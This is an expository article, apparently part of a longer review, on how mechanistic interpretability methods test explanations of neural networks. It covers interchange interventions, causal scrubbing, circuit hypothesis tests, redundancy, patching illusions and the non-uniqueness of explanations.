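An interchange intervention is the same swap, but the researcher first writes down an algorithm and works out what the swap should do. Suppose a network takes two pairs of shapes and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the results. For circle–circle and square–star, only the left pair matches, so the answer is "no". For circle–star and square–square, only the right pair matches, so the answer is also "no". If the researcher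 moves the result for the left pair from the second input to the first, the algorithm has "no match" for both pairs and answers "yes". The network should do the same when the researcher swaps the activations that supposedly hold that result. This prediction is demanding because neither input produces "yes" on its own. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

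Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests whether a hypothesis has left anything out:

1. State what information each component carries. A researcher might claim that one attention head carries only the position of the repeated name, and that most other heads carry nothing relevant.
2. Replace that head's activation with its activation on a random sentence in which the repeated name has the same position but everything else may differ.
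3. Replace the activations of the supposedly irrelevant heads with those from any random sentence.
4. Measure how much of the model's performance survives.

Here the hypothesis predicts that the swaps will make no difference. A large fall in performance means that the scrambled activations contained something the hypothesis left out. But a pass is only impressive if the hypothesis is specific, because a hypothesis that every detail of the input matters everywhere would permit no swaps and so would pass automatically.

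### Six circuits under test

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for circuits, which they defined as sets of connections between large components of a language model, such as attention heads. To run a circuit on its own, they usually replaced the activations on every connection outside it with activations from a slightly altered prompt. For example, they altered "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" by changing 1973 to 1901, which removes the constraint that the war must end after 1973.

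They tested for three ideal properties:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random example.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's performance has no statistical relationship to the full model's.
- Minimality: every connection in the circuit matters more than connections on a random path that the researchers add to it.

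Two of the six circuits came from models built from a written program, so the correct circuit was known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models.

| Circuit's task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence (built by hand) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Calculate the proportion of x's (built by hand) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continue a repeated pattern | Fail | Pass | Pass |
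| Complete the documentation of a Python function | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Identify the indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choose a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits for indirect objects and later years come from GPT-2 Small, while the two that did better come from smaller models. The null hypothesis in all three tests is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit can pass because the test is too weak to find a fault. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens in the equivalence and independence tests.

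The four discovered circuits did much better when compared with random ones. The indirect-object and later-year circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits 90% the size of the whole model. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. The circuits therefore show where the model does these tasks, but their boundaries are imprecise. Shi and colleagues could delete about half the connections in the later-year circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on how well each matched the model.

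For both GPT-2 circuits, replacing the entire model's activations with those from altered prompts did less damage than replacing only the circuit's activations. This didn't happen when Shi and colleagues set the activations to zero instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

### Two pathways into an OR gate

Even perfect measurements can fail to distinguish between two explanations. Méloux and colleagues give a small example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. A network has one input, $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

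| Intervention | Output when $X=0$ | Output when $X=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating unit A or unit B alone has no effect, so someone who tests one unit at a time may conclude that neither matters. But the output stops when both are ablated, so at least one of them must matter. Someone who then looks for the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour will find two, because each unit alone gives the right output for every input. Preferring small circuits doesn't help to choose between them, because exchanging A and B leaves the network exactly as it was.

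Setting each unit to 1 in turn singles out one explanation. Suppose $X$ is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1. The network outputs 1, but it would output 0 if only B mattered. Setting B to 1 refutes the claim that only A matters in the same way. The only explanation left is the circuit containing both units, which is larger than either circuit found by the search for a minimal one. Setting A or B to 1 here is an interchange intervention, since 1 is the value that each unit takes on the other input.

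Mice provide a biological parallel. While a mouse waits to make a learned movement, neurons on both sides of its brain prepare for the movement. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which researchers briefly silenced one side, and activity there quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Either side could keep the preparatory activity going and restore it in the other.

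After some ablations in language models, other components compensate, which is known as self-repair or the hydra effect. This redundancy is less tidy than the OR gate's because the backup is normally inactive. GPT-2 Small, for instance, has attention heads that copy the correct name in the indirect-object task, as well as "backup" heads that behave somewhat like them. Makelov and colleagues cite work from 2023 showing that such backups can cause patching to miss important components. Hu and colleagues add that the amount of self-repair varies between inputs, so researchers can't correct for it with a single number.

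### A patch that opens a new path

Patching can also make a part of the network look important when it isn't. Makelov and colleagues studied patches that change activations along only one direction. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the activations of $v$ on prompts A and B, the patched activation for prompt B is

$$h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

where $h_B$ is the original list of activations for B.

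Their toy network takes a number $x$ and computes three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$. Its output is $0h_1 + 2h_2 + 1h_3$, which equals $x$. Only the third value normally determines the output, because the first has a weight of 0 and the second, despite its weight of 2, is always 0. For input 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Patching them from input 5 along a direction that combines the first two values equally changes them to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, which matches the output for input 5, even though the third value hasn't changed. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the first value, which doesn't affect the output, and uses it to change the second, which does.

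Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. To find the direction the model uses to represent the repeated name's position, they used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until swapping along it has the intended effect. They searched in the eighth layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of ordinary neurons that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. For comparison, they also searched in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average.

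| What the patch replaced | Fall in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the residual stream behaves as expected if it carries the signal. The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when a component that cannot influence the model is removed. Patching the whole MLP, which includes that direction, makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They call this an interpretability illusion.

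Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They apply the same test to the third hidden value of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Patching it from 5 into 1 gives 5, as it should. Without the component that can't affect the output, the patch gives only 1.8 and loses 80% of its effect, so the test would reject the correct answer. Wu and colleagues see these directions as facts about how networks distribute information. They also point out that a patch that changes 4.2% of answers, in a model that solves 91.6% of cases, is simply a failure to find anything. Their own work on another model reached about 85%.

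The reply shows that removing the ineffective component isn't a reliable test by itself. But it doesn't account for the result of patching the whole MLP, which removes nothing and shows that the layer normally contributes almost nothing to the choice of name. The low rate of changed answers is a good reason to distrust the GPT-2 direction, but Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the effect in a second experiment, on recalling facts. There the patches did change the model's answer, and patching the whole MLP again had a negligible effect. They had also argued that three components that each shift the model's preference by half would together change an answer, so a small rate of changed answers can still matter.

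Part of the dispute is about what an explanation is for. Someone who wants to control the model can use the direction in the MLP, whatever it is called, but that direction would mislead someone who wants to know how the model solves the task on ordinary text.

### Counting explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, so an explanation had to specify which gates the network uses and which units implement them.

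They searched in two ways. First, they ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they counted the ways of assigning logic gates to its units that were consistent with the activations. The average was 535.8 per subnetwork, or about 45,500 explanations in total. Second, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that gave an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Both algorithms passed, in 159 different placements.

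Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one algorithm with only one placement, and none had only one interpreted circuit. These counts are too low because the researchers skipped the denser subnetworks.

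The totals also overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units. A network may compute something twice, as the OR gate does, in which case both placements are partly right. It is more troubling that two different algorithms achieved perfect scores in the same network, because interchange interventions are supposed to tell algorithms apart.

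It is uncertain how far this applies to large models. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models learn many more tasks, so they might also have fewer explanations. But the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

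### Any algorithm in any network

The direction $v$ in a patch is a simple way to specify where a network stores something. Researchers can allow more complicated encodings by using an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. They swap some of those numbers, then convert the list back with the map's inverse. Distributed alignment search normally allows only linear maps, which amount to rotations. But the definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, doesn't require the map to be linear, and some features seem to have non-linear encodings.

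Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the method can't fail. If the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. The proof makes several assumptions, chiefly that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, and that in every layer some activations would produce each possible answer. Under these assumptions, a powerful enough map can run the algorithm itself, by working out the input from the activations, calculating what the algorithm would do after the swap, and supplying activations that make the network output that answer.

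The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but the experiments also found alignments in networks that don't. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights and a simple algorithm that does the indirect-object task by storing the order of the names and then picking one. With a flexible map, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on models with random weights, at every size. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but the most flexible map worked almost perfectly from the start. A linear map came close to perfect only at the end of training.

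Two results make this problem less severe. First, the map's accuracy was low on test sentences with names that were not in its training data, so much of its success came from memorising names. Makelov and colleagues, by contrast, tested their directions on new names, objects and sentence templates. Second, in the task of comparing pairs, the flexible maps failed on an algorithm that starts by copying the first item. Their accuracy stayed at about 50%, which is what guessing would give. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small, but the failure shows that a map that exists in theory may be hard to find.

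A high score with a flexible map is therefore very weak evidence that a network implements an algorithm. Researchers can address this by testing on new kinds of input and running the same search on a random network. Restricting the map to linear functions also helps, and the scores of linear maps followed the model's progress more closely. But Sutter and colleagues admit they can't formally justify trusting linear maps more, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task.

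### Choosing the questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a common description of these problems. Fitting an explanation to a network is like fitting a curve to data, and the result depends on three choices: the questions $q$ that the explanation has to answer, the set of explanations allowed, and the measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation $e$ is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\,\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

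averaged over the questions. An explanation is identifiable if it alone has the lowest error. In the OR gate, if the only question is what the network outputs for each input, then A alone, B alone and both together all have an error of zero. Interchange intervention accuracy is one minus this error when the questions are swaps and each answer counts as simply right or wrong.

Adding interventions to the test can only shrink the set of explanations that pass it perfectly. Two extra interventions were enough for the OR gate, but Méloux and colleagues chose them knowing how the gate worked. In a large model, where redundant pathways may operate only in certain contexts, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. The XOR networks also show that several algorithms can describe the same network with perfect accuracy on interchange interventions.

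Another option is to prefer explanations with virtues such as simplicity and unifying power. Ayonrinde and Jaburi developed a framework of these virtues in a second paper from 2025, drawing on the philosophy of science. Scientists rely on such preferences, and they are the natural remedy when an alignment map can fit anything. They work less well for redundant networks. Two explanations of the OR gate tie for simplest, and each gives wrong answers when someone sets the other unit to 1. It would also be odd to reject an entirely different account because it uses one more unit than its rival. Unifying power seems a better guide here than size, since an explanation that also covers interventions and new inputs has had more chances to fail.

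Researchers can also report every explanation that fits. For the OR gate, they would report after the ablations that either pathway may be enough. This is more useful than naming one pathway, because an engineer would then know that disabling A won't switch the behaviour off. A list of 45,500 explanations would be too long to use, but researchers could report what the explanations have in common, such as a unit that appears in all of them. They could also look for inputs where the explanations predict different results, which would be the best inputs to test next.

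A preference for simpler explanations is most useful before the experiment, for limiting the candidate explanations, and new interventions are the best way to eliminate those that remain. If several survive, choosing one to publish because it is easier to draw would be another form of hand-picking.

### One true algorithm?

Realists about interpretability think a network implements a particular algorithm that researchers can discover. Méloux and colleagues prefer to judge explanations by whether they help people predict and control a network, but don't think their argument refutes realism. Identifiability is a problem for both sides, because realists also need evidence that singles out the true algorithm.

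The OR gate is consistent with realism, because there is a fact about how it works and an experiment reveals it. The explanation that mentions both units is true, and those that mention only one are false. Much of the non-uniqueness in real networks may be of this kind.

Makelov and colleagues' toy network is a harder case. Its weights are all known, so no experiment could reveal anything more about it. Yet they concede that the difference between its "faithful" and "illusory" directions is artificial, because rotating the hidden layer swaps their roles. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the computation $x - x + x$, which copies its input in two different ways, and argue that a network can have several correct abstractions at once. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world with different quantities but make identical predictions.

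Realists can accept this if they give up the idea that every network has exactly one correct algorithmic description. They can still say that each description is true or false of the network, and that the true ones must agree about every possible intervention. This is a weaker position than believing there is a single algorithm to find, but it is strong enough for most safety work. If two explanations agree on every tested prompt, an auditor doesn't need to know which is more fundamental, but does need to know whether they predict different behaviour on any untested prompt.
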